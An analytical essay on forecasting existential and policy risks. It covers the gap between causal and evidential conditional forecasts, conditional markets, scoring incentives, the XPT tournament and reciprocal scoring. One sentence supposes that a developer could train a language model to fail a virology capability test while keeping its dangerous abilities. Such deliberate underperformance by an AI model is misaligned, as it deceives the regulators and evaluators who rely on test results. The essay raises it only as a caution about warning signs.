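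Forecasters can face this problem even if they all know everything there is to know. Anders_H, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), imagines seven equally likely futures. North Korea's leader stays in power in four of them and launches a nuclear attack on the United States in two of those four. The winner of the US election affects neither his survival nor the attack. Hillary Clinton wins in two of the four futures where the leader survives and in one of the three where rebels overthrow him. Jeb Bush wins in the other four futures. An attack happens in one of Clinton's three futures and one of Bush's four. Voters who compared the conditional probabilities of attack, 1/3 and 1/4, would choose Bush for safety, although the risk is 2/7 whomever they choose.

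### What scoring and betting reward

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards the evidential forecast. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus introduced "conditional pairs", in which users forecast an event twice, first assuming that another event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. In the launch example, the community gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that Metaculus scores only the forecast whose assumption came true. In the example with two worlds, a forecaster who gave the causal answer of 2.4% would be scored only if governments adopted the policy. The catastrophe happens in 7.6% of those futures, so a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a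 forecaster who says 7.6%.

In its announcement of conditional pairs, Metaculus tells question-writers that a good pair may link a cause to its effect or join two events that share a cause. It also describes the feature as a step towards understanding "the impact of particular events and policy decisions", which would require pairs that link a cause to its effect.

Conditional markets involve the same selection, because traders bet on U and the market refunds every bet unless C happens. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government based on such markets, which he calls futarchy. Citizens would vote on how to measure welfare, markets would estimate welfare under each policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the highest estimate.

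If the decision depends on the price, refunds create a further distortion. In a simplified version of Dynomight's example, an official will act only if the market puts the chance of success above 25%. The price is 30%, but one trader thinks the true chance is 20%. If the trader is right, other people will probably come to agree, the price will drop below 25%, and the market will refund the bet. If the trader is wrong, the bet will stand and probably lose. Traders with doubts have little to gain from betting, so they stay out and the price remains too high.

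### The coin market

In June 2025 Dynomight used a thought experiment to show that a conditional market can rank two options in the wrong order. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to land the same way on every flip, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders can buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Anyone who wants heads should choose coin A, but Dynomight predicted that traders would pay more for coin B.

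Bolton Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold, a play-money betting site. The rule was that everyone would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading ended. Coin B's price soon rose to 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), an article from the site's newsletter.

The traders' behavior was rational. Say a trader buys a coin B contract for q dollars before the truth comes out. There is a 59% chance that the coin always lands heads, in which case its price jumps to about $1, the organizer flips it and the contract pays $1. There is a 41% chance that it always lands tails, in which case its price collapses, the organizer flips coin A instead and the trader gets q back. The trader breaks even when

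q = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × q

0.59 × q = 0.59, so q = 1

Any price below $1 is a bargain. At 90 cents, a buyer gains 10 cents 59% of the time and otherwise loses nothing, for an expected profit of 5.9 cents. The price is an accurate forecast of how coin B will land if the organizer flips it. It doesn't show how coin B would land if someone flipped it regardless, which is what a decision-maker would want to know.

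The price could have stopped at 90 cents because traders expected occasional mistakes. Let α be the chance that the organizer flips the wrong coin. The break-even price becomes

q = 0.59 × (1 − α) / (0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α)

An error rate of 5% gives a price of 96 cents, and 14% gives 90 cents. Some traders may also have been unwilling to tie up their play money for a small profit. A random decision removes the bias. At an error rate of 50%, the choice of coin has nothing to do with whether coin B is good, so the price falls to 59 cents, the true chance of heads.

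The newsletter article objects that the experiment is artificial, since real decision-makers never know the exact odds, rarely learn the truth on schedule and don't have to follow a single market automatically. These are fair criticisms of the experiment as a model of government, but the bias only requires traders to expect that someone will learn something important before the decision. For example, when a government plans to expand a safety program only if a pilot succeeds, a forecast that assumes the expansion also assumes a successful pilot, so it makes the program look better than current evidence suggests.

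### Can better design remove the bias?

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin market's prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He calls this "decision selection bias" and says it occurs only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone uses that information to decide. To keep information from arriving between the price and the decision, he proposes that organizers announce the decision just before making it and allow people who know what the decision-makers know to trade.

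Dynomight had already described a version with an unpredictable ending. Every day, the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading and settles the market immediately, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number changes nothing. Traders can't tell which will come first, the settlement or the revelation, so the price is biased even when the decision is made by the rules in force at that moment. If the two are equally likely to come first and the organizer flips coin B whenever the settlement does, the break-even price solves

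q = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × q)

which gives about 74 cents. Coin B would beat coin A's 60 cents, and the organizer would flip the slightly worse coin. Hanson answers that a decision-maker who doesn't know when to act should treat each moment as a separate decision with three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. The market for each moment would run just before it, leaving no time for new information.

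Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* considers a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only that the share prices with and without the executive lie within an oval of possible pairs, while the board knows the exact pair. Hanson draws an oval for which market prices favor keeping an executive who should go. He chose the shape as a worst case, and his charts of other shapes suggest to him that such reversals are rare. He concludes that causal and conditional estimates differ only if the decision rests on information that the prices don't contain. The two-world example meets this condition because governments respond to dangers that forecasters can't see.

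Dynomight went further and argued that no payout rule can make traders bid their true beliefs when the market cancels some bets. In one example, two traders bet on whether a coin will land heads, in a market that cancels all bets if the final price is below a threshold. They agree on how likely cancellation is and on everything that will happen if the bets stand, but disagree on how likely heads is if the bets are canceled. Both expect the same return under any payout formula, because the market cancels all bets in the only case they disagree about. They will therefore pay the same price for the contract despite disagreeing about the coin's overall chance of heads, so no price can reveal that chance.

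But the proof concerns the price in a single market, and a decision-maker choosing between two options only needs the better one to have the higher price. A trader whose bid would tip the decision also has a reason to bid honestly, because that bet will stand. Even in Bailey's market, the right coin had the higher price when trading ended, because by then everyone knew which kind of coin B was.

Hanson's remedy suits a company board that knows exactly when it will decide, but it is much harder to apply to policies against catastrophe. In the nuclear survey described above, specialists answered in 2024 about policies that governments might adopt as late as 2033. In the meantime, governments would keep learning about their rivals' intentions and weapons, which is the information that forecasters lack.

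The most reliable solution is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the market refunds everyone and the decision-maker does as they like, including following the market's prices. On 20, the bets take effect and a coin toss settles the decision. Traders then have to estimate what happens when the policy is chosen at random, which is the causal forecast. Hanson describes a version in which a coin toss decides if two dice both land on one.

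The bets must take effect only when the decision is random. In the two-world example, suppose governments decided by coin toss 5% of the time and otherwise behaved as before. If forecasters considered every decision, random or not, they would still estimate the risk at 6.9% with the policy and 2.9% without it. If they considered only the coin tosses, they would get the true figures of 2.4% and 4.8%.

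A government that sometimes decides at random will sometimes choose badly. Hanson regards random inaction as much less harmful than random action, and suggests that a government reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. That would improve the forecasts for leaving things as they are but could leave the forecasts for adopting a change biased. Another of Dynomight's suggestions is to act on unpopular options one time in ten and multiply the bets on them by ten, so that traders' expected winnings stay the same whether or not the price passes the threshold. Few people would accept either scheme for decisions that might start a nuclear war, and Dynomight hopes that NATO won't randomize its decision about a no-fly zone.

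Other methods are easier to carry out but less reliable. A market could count only elections that nearly tie, where the winner is close to random. But a disputed result may itself be dangerous, and the forecast would then describe how the candidates perform under unusual conditions. Organizers can also set the condition for next month and measure the outcome years later. This prevents the outcome from causing the condition, but something else may still cause both. In Dynomight's example, a company's new billionaire owner is rumored to hate the chief executive, and to want to dismiss them and then ruin the company out of spite. Dismissing the executive would look disastrous even if the executive was terrible.

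### Asking people for the causal forecast

Surveys avoid the problems that refunded bets cause in conditional markets. But a respondent asked for the risk "if governments adopt the policy" might reasonably say 7.6% or 2.4%, depending on how they read the question.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give an example of how the gap can mislead. They imagine asking forecasters how many people in the US will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks for at least three months, and how many if it doesn't. Masks could reduce deaths, but a rising death toll could also increase support for a mandate. A forecaster who is convinced that the mandate would save lives might therefore predict more deaths with it than without it.

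Their solution is the wording that Karger recommended again in 2022, which asks forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and all else stays the same. The policy has to take effect immediately because a forecaster asked in March 2020 about a mandate beginning in March 2021 would have to imagine every state the epidemic might have reached by then. Karger and colleagues treat the difference between this forecast and the unconditional one as a direct estimate of the policy's effect, though they acknowledge that a method that works in theory may not work in practice. They also note that the unconditional forecast may include some chance that the policy is adopted later, and suggest asking for another forecast that assumes it is not implemented immediately. The extra forecast is worth asking for, because in the example with two worlds, a baseline that rules out the policy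 would change the estimated reduction from a third to the true figure of a half.

The nuclear survey told respondents to count only a policy's own effects, so its results are meant as causal estimates. The answers don't show whether respondents followed that instruction. Someone who imagines all the nuclear-armed states joining a communications network may find it hard not to imagine better relations among them too. If so, part of the 25% reduction that specialists expected from the network would be due to the better relations.

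Some policies are also hard to imagine with everything else unchanged. For instance, every nuclear-armed state would have to ratify a test-ban treaty tomorrow while distrusting the others as much as it does today. Question-writers can make the task easier by specifying a cause for the policy that is unrelated to the level of danger. Forecasters might assume, for example, that a court ends the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons in a case that began years before any crisis. That ruling would not be evidence of how dangerous the world is, so the evidential and causal forecasts would be the same, as they would be if a coin toss had decided the policy.

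Forecasters also need to know which consequences count. FutureSearch tells its automated forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, with the instruction "Do not hold everyone else's behavior fixed". A grant may attract other donors, and the company counts that as part of the grant's effect. FutureSearch says the method requires a specific decision-maker who provides the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants usually meet these conditions, but an arms treaty has many decision-makers, takes years to negotiate and allows its members to withdraw. FutureSearch's evidence that the method works is its own reading of the forecaster's reasoning, and the company acknowledges that it hasn't fixed the training pause example.

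A survey can instead ask for the effect directly, for example by what percentage the policy alone would change the risk. Forecasters are then less likely to mistake the question for an evidential one. However, their answers can't be checked against events, because we will see what happens with the policy or without it, never both. In a conditional pair, one of the two forecasts can be checked, but a high score may reflect knowledge of when governments act rather than of what their policies do. Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring to give forecasters an incentive to be accurate on questions that events can't settle.

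Respondents can also forecast the risk with and without the policy in each world, then weight each forecast by the probability of that world. This gives the causal figures of 2.4% and 4.8%. Anders_H proposes doing this with separate markets but doubts that it is feasible. People may disagree about which common causes matter, and the number of forecasts doubles with each yes-or-no cause added. Five such causes make 32 possible worlds, so each policy needs 64 forecasts, one with it and one without it in each world.

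Other studies don't try to get causal answers. McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in their conditional trees can be causal but don't need to be, and that they didn't examine whether the experts they interviewed had causes in mind. One of their questions asked participants to suppose that by 2070 no artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities) has passed tests of whether it is aligned with human intentions. On average, this multiplied the experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was probably no AGI at all. That inference is sensible, but it gives no reason to think that governments could make the world safer by obstructing alignment research.

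### When the evidential forecast is the useful one

McCaslin and colleagues wanted warning signs, so the evidential forecast is the right one for them. One of their questions asked forecasters to suppose that by 2030 a panel of experts believes that pathogens capable of causing human extinction are possible and will soon be cheap and practical to make. This condition multiplied the superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI by 1.9 on average. The panel's opinion wouldn't cause the danger, and changing its members' minds wouldn't reduce it, but a government that heard the panel's conclusion would still have good reason to worry.

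The same is true of the laboratory test in the biosecurity study. An official watching for a language model that matches a team of virologists needs to know how high the risk is once such a model exists, whatever brought it about. The adoption of a policy can also be a warning sign. An insurer who hears that governments have rushed through emergency measures should use 7.6%, since the insurer has no say in the policy and wants to know how high the risk is now that it has been adopted.

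Warning signs become less useful when people start trying to influence them. If governments restricted models that did well on the virology test, a developer could train its model to fail the test while leaving its other abilities intact. Forecasters who relied on the old relationship between test scores and risk would lower their estimates of the risk, even though the model was just as dangerous.

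## How can a tournament be run when its questions never resolve?

Careful wording can make clear whether a question is about causes or evidence, but it doesn't motivate forecasters to work hard on the answer or report it honestly. Tournaments do that by scoring forecasts against outcomes. A question about human extinction before 2100 won't resolve in time for the scores to be useful, and it may never resolve.

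### What a proper scoring rule assumes

Let p be the forecaster's true belief that an event will happen, and f the forecast they report. The Brier penalty is 2(1 − f)² if the event happens and 2f² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

2p(1 − f)² + 2(1 − p)f²

The slope of this expression is 4(f − p), which is zero only when f = p, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), which is highest when f = p. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that infinitely many rules make the honest report best in expectation.

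All of this assumes that the forecaster collects the score whether or not the event happens, and cares about it equally in both cases. Extinction breaks the assumption completely. Suppose an organizer promises to pay K dollars minus the Brier penalty in 2100. Nobody collects anything if humanity is extinct, so the forecaster's expected payment is

(1 − p) × (K − 2f²)

The best report is f = 0 whatever the forecaster believes, for example that extinction has a 10% chance or almost none.

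### Late payment

For catastrophes that leave survivors, the problem is the long wait for payment. At 5% interest, $1,000 paid in 2100 was worth about $22 in 2022, and most adults who made a forecast in 2022 will be dead by then. The reward for honesty is much smaller. If the organizer pays $1,000 per Brier point, a forecaster who believes 5% but reports 10% loses $5 on average, which was worth 11 cents in 2022.

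Waiting also distorts forecasts when one answer can be confirmed sooner than the other. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a leading forecaster on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. A "yes" would bring the forecaster a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when they probably wouldn't care about their score. Questions about catastrophes work the same way, since a "yes" could come at any time but a "no" only at the deadline. Forecasters who care only about their score over the next few years would have reason to overstate the probability of a catastrophe they expect to survive.

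One way around both problems is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now and be repaid with interest in 2100 if humanity survives. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 6% should accept a debt only 6.4% larger than an ordinary one (1/0.94 times as large). Spread over 78 years, that adds about 0.08 percentage points to the annual interest rate. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should accept an extra 0.013 points. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about interest rates, inflation and whether the pessimist's heirs would honor the debt.

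### The branch that nobody scores

A tournament about interventions also can't score its estimate of what a policy does, which is the difference between the forecasts with and without the policy. As with Metaculus's conditional pairs and refunded market bets, it can score only the forecast whose assumption comes true.

This weakens the penalty for exaggeration. The nuclear specialists gave the crisis communications network a 15% chance of adoption. A forecaster who believes the risk with the network is 5% but reports 10% would normally face an expected penalty of 0.005 Brier points. With a 15% chance that the forecast counts, the penalty falls to 0.00075, and for a policy with a 1% chance of adoption it falls to 0.00005. A campaigner could claim almost any benefit or danger for a policy that governments are unlikely to adopt, with little effect on their expected score. The immediate-adoption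 wording that Karger and colleagues recommend removes even this small penalty, because no government adopts a treaty on the day a survey closes.

### How little a run of quiet years proves

Suppose payment, mortality and missing branches were no problem, and the organizer could just wait. One forecaster gives each of many rare disasters a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. How many of these disasters must fail to happen before the evidence clearly favors the lower forecast?

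The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened according to one forecast divided by its probability according to the other. When a disaster doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so one "no" hardly favors anybody. If the questions are independent, the ratios multiply. For odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for strong evidence:

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20

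n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 ≈ 331

Suppose one forecaster gives each catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a rival gives it 1%. About 330 independent questions must all resolve "no" to favor the first forecaster by about 20 to 1. If 0.1% is correct, the chance of this happening is 72%. A single "yes" favors the rival by 10 to 1, which cancels the evidence from about 254 questions that resolved "no".

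Measuring a policy's effect is harder still. Take the nuclear specialists' 5% risk and the 3.75% they expected with the communications network:

n = ln 20 / ln(0.9625/0.95) = 2.996 / 0.01307 ≈ 229

That is roughly 230 independent periods without a catastrophe. Each period in the survey lasts about two decades, so the test would take some 4,600 years. Even this figure is too optimistic, because if the true risk were 3.75%, the chance of getting through 229 periods without a catastrophe would be only about 1 in 6,300. Anyone who saw that happen should conclude that both forecasts were far too high.

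A fairer calculation includes the catastrophes that would occur if the risk were 3.75%. Each one favors the 5% forecast by 1.33 to 1, so the average gain in the logarithm of the ratio is 0.9625 × 0.01307 − 0.0375 × 0.2877, or about 0.0018 per period. Reaching 20 to 1 then takes about 1,670 periods. By the same calculation, a forecaster who correctly gives 30% to each of a series of events needs only about 36 questions to reach 20 to 1 against a rival who gives them 50%.

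Ordinary tournaments deliberately avoid extreme probabilities. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the intelligence agency behind the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters chose events that question-writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The paper replies to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had dismissed superforecasting as useless for extreme events. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods should fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. They also set out the critics' argument that it might take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about such events, and that even then history would have run only once.

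They answer that the alternative also depends on probabilities. A government that rejects forecasts and guards against every systemic risk still has to decide which dangers are too far-fetched to guard against, and that decision will depend on someone's unstated guess about how likely they are. This is a good argument for making the guesses explicit, but stating them doesn't make them any easier to check.

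Asking about many different dangers only partly makes up for not being able to observe many centuries, because the dangers are correlated. A war between great powers, for example, would raise the chance of a nuclear attack, an engineered epidemic and a reckless deployment of AI. Three hundred questions that depend on whether such a war happens may provide little more information than a handful.

### Prizes that reward something other than belief

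Prizes can also distort forecasts on questions that do resolve. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty if every forecaster is paid in proportion to their score, but most contests give prizes only to the top few. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results explained that he had modeled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

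With rare disasters, the same incentive pushes forecasts towards zero. A forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and reports that against a rival's 0.5%, wins only if it happens. By reporting less than 0.5%, the forecaster would have a 99% chance of winning by their own estimate.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated the effect for a forecaster who knows the true odds and competes against 30 others over five questions. Honest reports put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The incentive to distort shrinks a lot after about ten questions. Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing information. The organizers of a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes had to require written comments after the first round. Sempere and Lawsen also heard from one of Metaculus's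 top ten forecasters, who had commented less after realizing it was better for them not to share.

A flaw in a scoring formula can have much larger effects. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, multiplied each person's average Brier score by the share of the question's life in which they had a forecast in place, but that life ended as soon as the question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise the question runs for a year. A wrong forecast in those two weeks counts in full if the event happens, and for only 2/52 if it doesn't. The forecaster should minimize

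0.1 × (1 − f)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × f²

For an event with a 10% chance, the minimum is at f = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a question posed at the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis about a nuclear exchange in the next two years would have had this defect in full. Weighting each forecast by the question's planned length fixes this.

The cure for prizes is to add chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the strictly best choice. For any set of outcomes, such a contest has only a limited number of possible winners, while a forecaster can report any probability at all, so different reports must sometimes give the same chance of winning. They propose a lottery. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each wins with a probability of

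½ × (1 + own score − rival's score)

A forecaster can't change the rival's score, so the best strategy is to report honestly, which maximizes their own expected score. However, the lottery only slightly favors the better forecaster. If one person gives a disaster 0.1% and the other 1%, and the disaster doesn't happen, the first has a 50.005% chance of winning. A version with many separate lotteries picks the best forecaster almost surely as the number of events grows, but it needs independent events that resolve, which a tournament on extinction lacks.

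### The design of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was designed to work around these obstacles. It ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on the main threats. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. For the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period.

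Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, read and criticized one another's arguments, and revised their forecasts over several stages, with superforecasters and experts trying to persuade each other. The solo stage records what each person thought before a confident teammate could influence them.

The organizers asked about dates in 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. They could score the early forecasts while participants were still around to collect rewards. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to measure, over the coming decades, whether people who were accurate about 2024 are also accurate about 2030 and 2050. If they are, their forecasts for 2100 deserve more weight. This infers accuracy on one kind of question from accuracy on another, and the first step is already weak because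 FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

For the distant dates, participants earned money by predicting what other participants would forecast, which gave them a result within months and worked even for extinction. The XPT also paid for persuasive written reasons. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues had suggested judging an explanation by how much it improved its readers' forecasts:

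persuasiveness = average of (old forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and an argument earns the amount by which it reduces the reader's squared error. If an argument moves a reader from 30% to 50% and the event happens, it earns 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, it earns 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16, so a writer doesn't gain by moving readers toward the wrong answer. But the formula needs an outcome, so it can't be used for arguments about extinction until it is too late to reward anyone. Rewarding persuasion alone wouldn't require an outcome, but it would favor the best writers.

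The XPT's design did not address the problem of the unscored branch, because the tournament mostly asked how likely disasters were, not how policies would affect them.

### What participants forecast, and how little they moved

The medians for 2100 were far apart.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
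| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who rated one danger as high-risk tended to rate the others the same way, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle whether the superforecasters or the experts were right about extinction. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio in favor of the superforecasters will be 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the experts by 20 to 9, which is still weak evidence.

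The organizers had expected discussion to bring the groups closer together. Morris, who wrote up the lessons of the tournament with FRI, reports that on the questions with the widest initial gaps, such as extinction caused by AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found the same after four months of discussion, which they consider puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think people more likely looked for evidence to confirm their views when the risk of an embarrassing result was remote. In support, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

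That pattern has other explanations. A person can consistently believe that AI will be harmless in 2024 and deadly by 2100, and would then look extreme only on the distant questions. The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. In comments on FRI's announcement, one participant recalls spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and feeling no connection to a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another doubts that comment threads could handle such complex topics. A third commenter points to dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas.

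Participants in a later FRI project barely converged despite having more time. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project involved 22 people with opposing views on AI, one side putting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at around 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic, and Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end. Poor discussion may have contributed to the XPT's result, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

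### Adapting the design to rank interventions

A tournament meant to compare policies should keep several parts of the XPT. Precise definitions matter even more for policies than for disasters, because people who imagine different treaties will give estimates that can't be compared. The tournament should include both groups and report their forecasts separately, since a pooled median would hide a sixfold gap. It should also keep the solo forecasts and the written reasons, which can show whether a participant expects a policy to reduce danger or treats its adoption as a sign of danger.

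The questions need the biggest change. Morris recommends asking how likely the event is under different policy paths, rather than how likely it is overall. To estimate a policy's effect, each participant should forecast the same outcome with the policy imposed immediately and with it ruled out, and should do this for every policy on the list. If pessimists assess one treaty and optimists another, a difference between the forecasters can look like a difference between the treaties. Each policy needs two forecasts from every participant, so the list has to be short. The XPT spread its participants over dozens of questions, but a policy tournament would do better with perhaps six policies, one or two outcomes, and teams small enough to hold a conversation.

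Organizers should pay everyone in proportion to a proper score, or by lottery, and never pay only the top few. For teams, Sempere and Lawsen suggest tying each member's payment to the accuracy of the group's forecasts, so that nobody gains by keeping useful information from teammates. Some questions should be conditional forecasts about nearer events, such as whether laboratories report fewer accidents within two years of a new rule. The organizers can score those if the condition comes true, which slightly lowers the expected payment for careless or partisan answers.

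Some scholars want scoring rules to penalize forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues reject this, arguing that forecasters should report unbiased probabilities and policymakers should decide how cautious to be. That is the right choice for ranking policies, because rewarding inflated risks would inflate every estimated benefit, especially for policies against the dangers that are easiest to exaggerate.

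The XPT's method of asking for small probabilities also needs improvement. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages, the answers were about six orders of magnitude lower. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. Morris proposes asking participants whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. For interventions, organizers could avoid tiny numbers altogether by asking which of two policies would prevent more risk. However, a government couldn't judge from a ranking alone whether the best policy is worth its cost.

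Karger and colleagues' plan for a "risk-mitigation tournament" combines several of these ideas. Two teams independently forecast each policy's effect, explain their reasoning, and predict the other team's forecasts. The exercise stops if the teams rank the policies the same way; otherwise, each team reads the other's reasons and forecasts again. The teams also estimate each policy's effect on each branch of a conditional tree, for example with and without rapid progress in AI, so that researchers can see where the teams disagree.

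The plan includes a check for bias towards existing policies. Organizers describe a $10 billion-a-year asteroid-monitoring system first as something society already pays for, and then as one option among several. If saving lives is the only goal, the system should get the same rank both times.

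## Can forecasters be scored against one another?

When an outcome won't be known in time to score a forecast, organizers can score it against other people's forecasts. This is called intersubjective scoring, and the XPT used it for forecasts about distant dates. In 2021, Karger and colleagues introduced reciprocal scoring, a version designed for judging policies.

### How two teams can score each other

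Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Suppose the question is how much a test-ban treaty would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Each forecaster researches the question, discusses it with teammates and submits a number. The organizers then pay each forecaster according to how close that number is to the other team's median. The payment shrinks with the square of the distance, so if the other team's median is a 10% cut, someone who said 20% loses 25 times as much as someone who said 12%.

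Neither team knows what the other will say, but each knows that the other consists of careful people trying to be accurate. The best way to predict the other team's conclusion is to research the question and follow the evidence. Both teams reason this way, so the truth is the natural answer for them to agree on.

However, forecasters rewarded for agreeing with one another can also agree on a false answer. Karger and colleagues describe Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is stable once all three give it, because anyone who then switches alone loses the prize. To rule out the answers that take less effort, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the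 serious modeling, that the others know somebody does, and that everyone who does it expects the rest to reach the same figure.

The last assumption is harder to defend for catastrophe forecasts. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction caused by AI after months of discussion. If careful research leads people to such different answers, the teams may instead converge on a well-known published figure. A forecaster whose own research points to 0.2% will earn more by reporting 1% if a famous survey said 1% and the other team is likely to repeat it. Shared mistakes are even harder to detect, because two teams that trust the same flawed study can predict each other perfectly and collect the full prize.

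Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which forecasters do best by reporting honestly. Each forecaster receives one noisy but unbiased clue about the answer and cares about both being right and winning the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster thinks is true and what they expect others to say. Both equal the forecaster's own clue, so everyone reports that clue.

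This result depends on forecasters having no earlier information in common. Suppose instead that everyone starts from the same published estimate, and that an honest forecaster would give a weight of w to their own clue and the rest to the published estimate. If α is how much forecasters care about the truth and π is how much they care about the prize, the weight they actually give to their own clue is

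a = αw / (α + π(1 − w))

With w at one half and α equal to π, the weight falls from a half to a third. If the prize matters four times as much as the truth, the weight falls to a sixth, and if only the prize matters, everyone repeats the published estimate. In Karger and colleagues' model, a larger prize leads to more research. When forecasters share a starting point, a larger prize also gives them a reason to report less of what they find.

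Karger and colleagues suggest defenses against some of these problems. A forecaster might ignore useful information, such as an untranslated article, because the other team probably hasn't seen it, so they recommend large teams. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But the prize depends on the other team's median, so whoever finds the article must also persuade many of their teammates. To discourage laziness, they recommend requiring visible contributions to the team's discussion. To deter cheating, they recommend anonymous membership and more than two teams, since two friends on opposite sides could otherwise agree on a number. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that the method also needs forecasters to be good and to know that the others are good. If many are poor, the skilled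 ones will predict and report the poor answer.

### The experiment with questions that resolved

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on 1,284 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, less than four weeks ahead, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney, new COVID-19 cases in India and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity they gave a middle estimate, which the true value was equally likely to be above or below, and four other estimates to show their uncertainty.

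The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the forecasters closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

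| Group | People | Error of middle estimate | Error of all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal group's middle estimates were clearly better than the control group's (p = 0.001) and about as good as the Brier group's (p = 0.40). Across all five estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). The advantage over the control group was small on any single question, and it was statistically clear on only two of the ten and borderline on a third.

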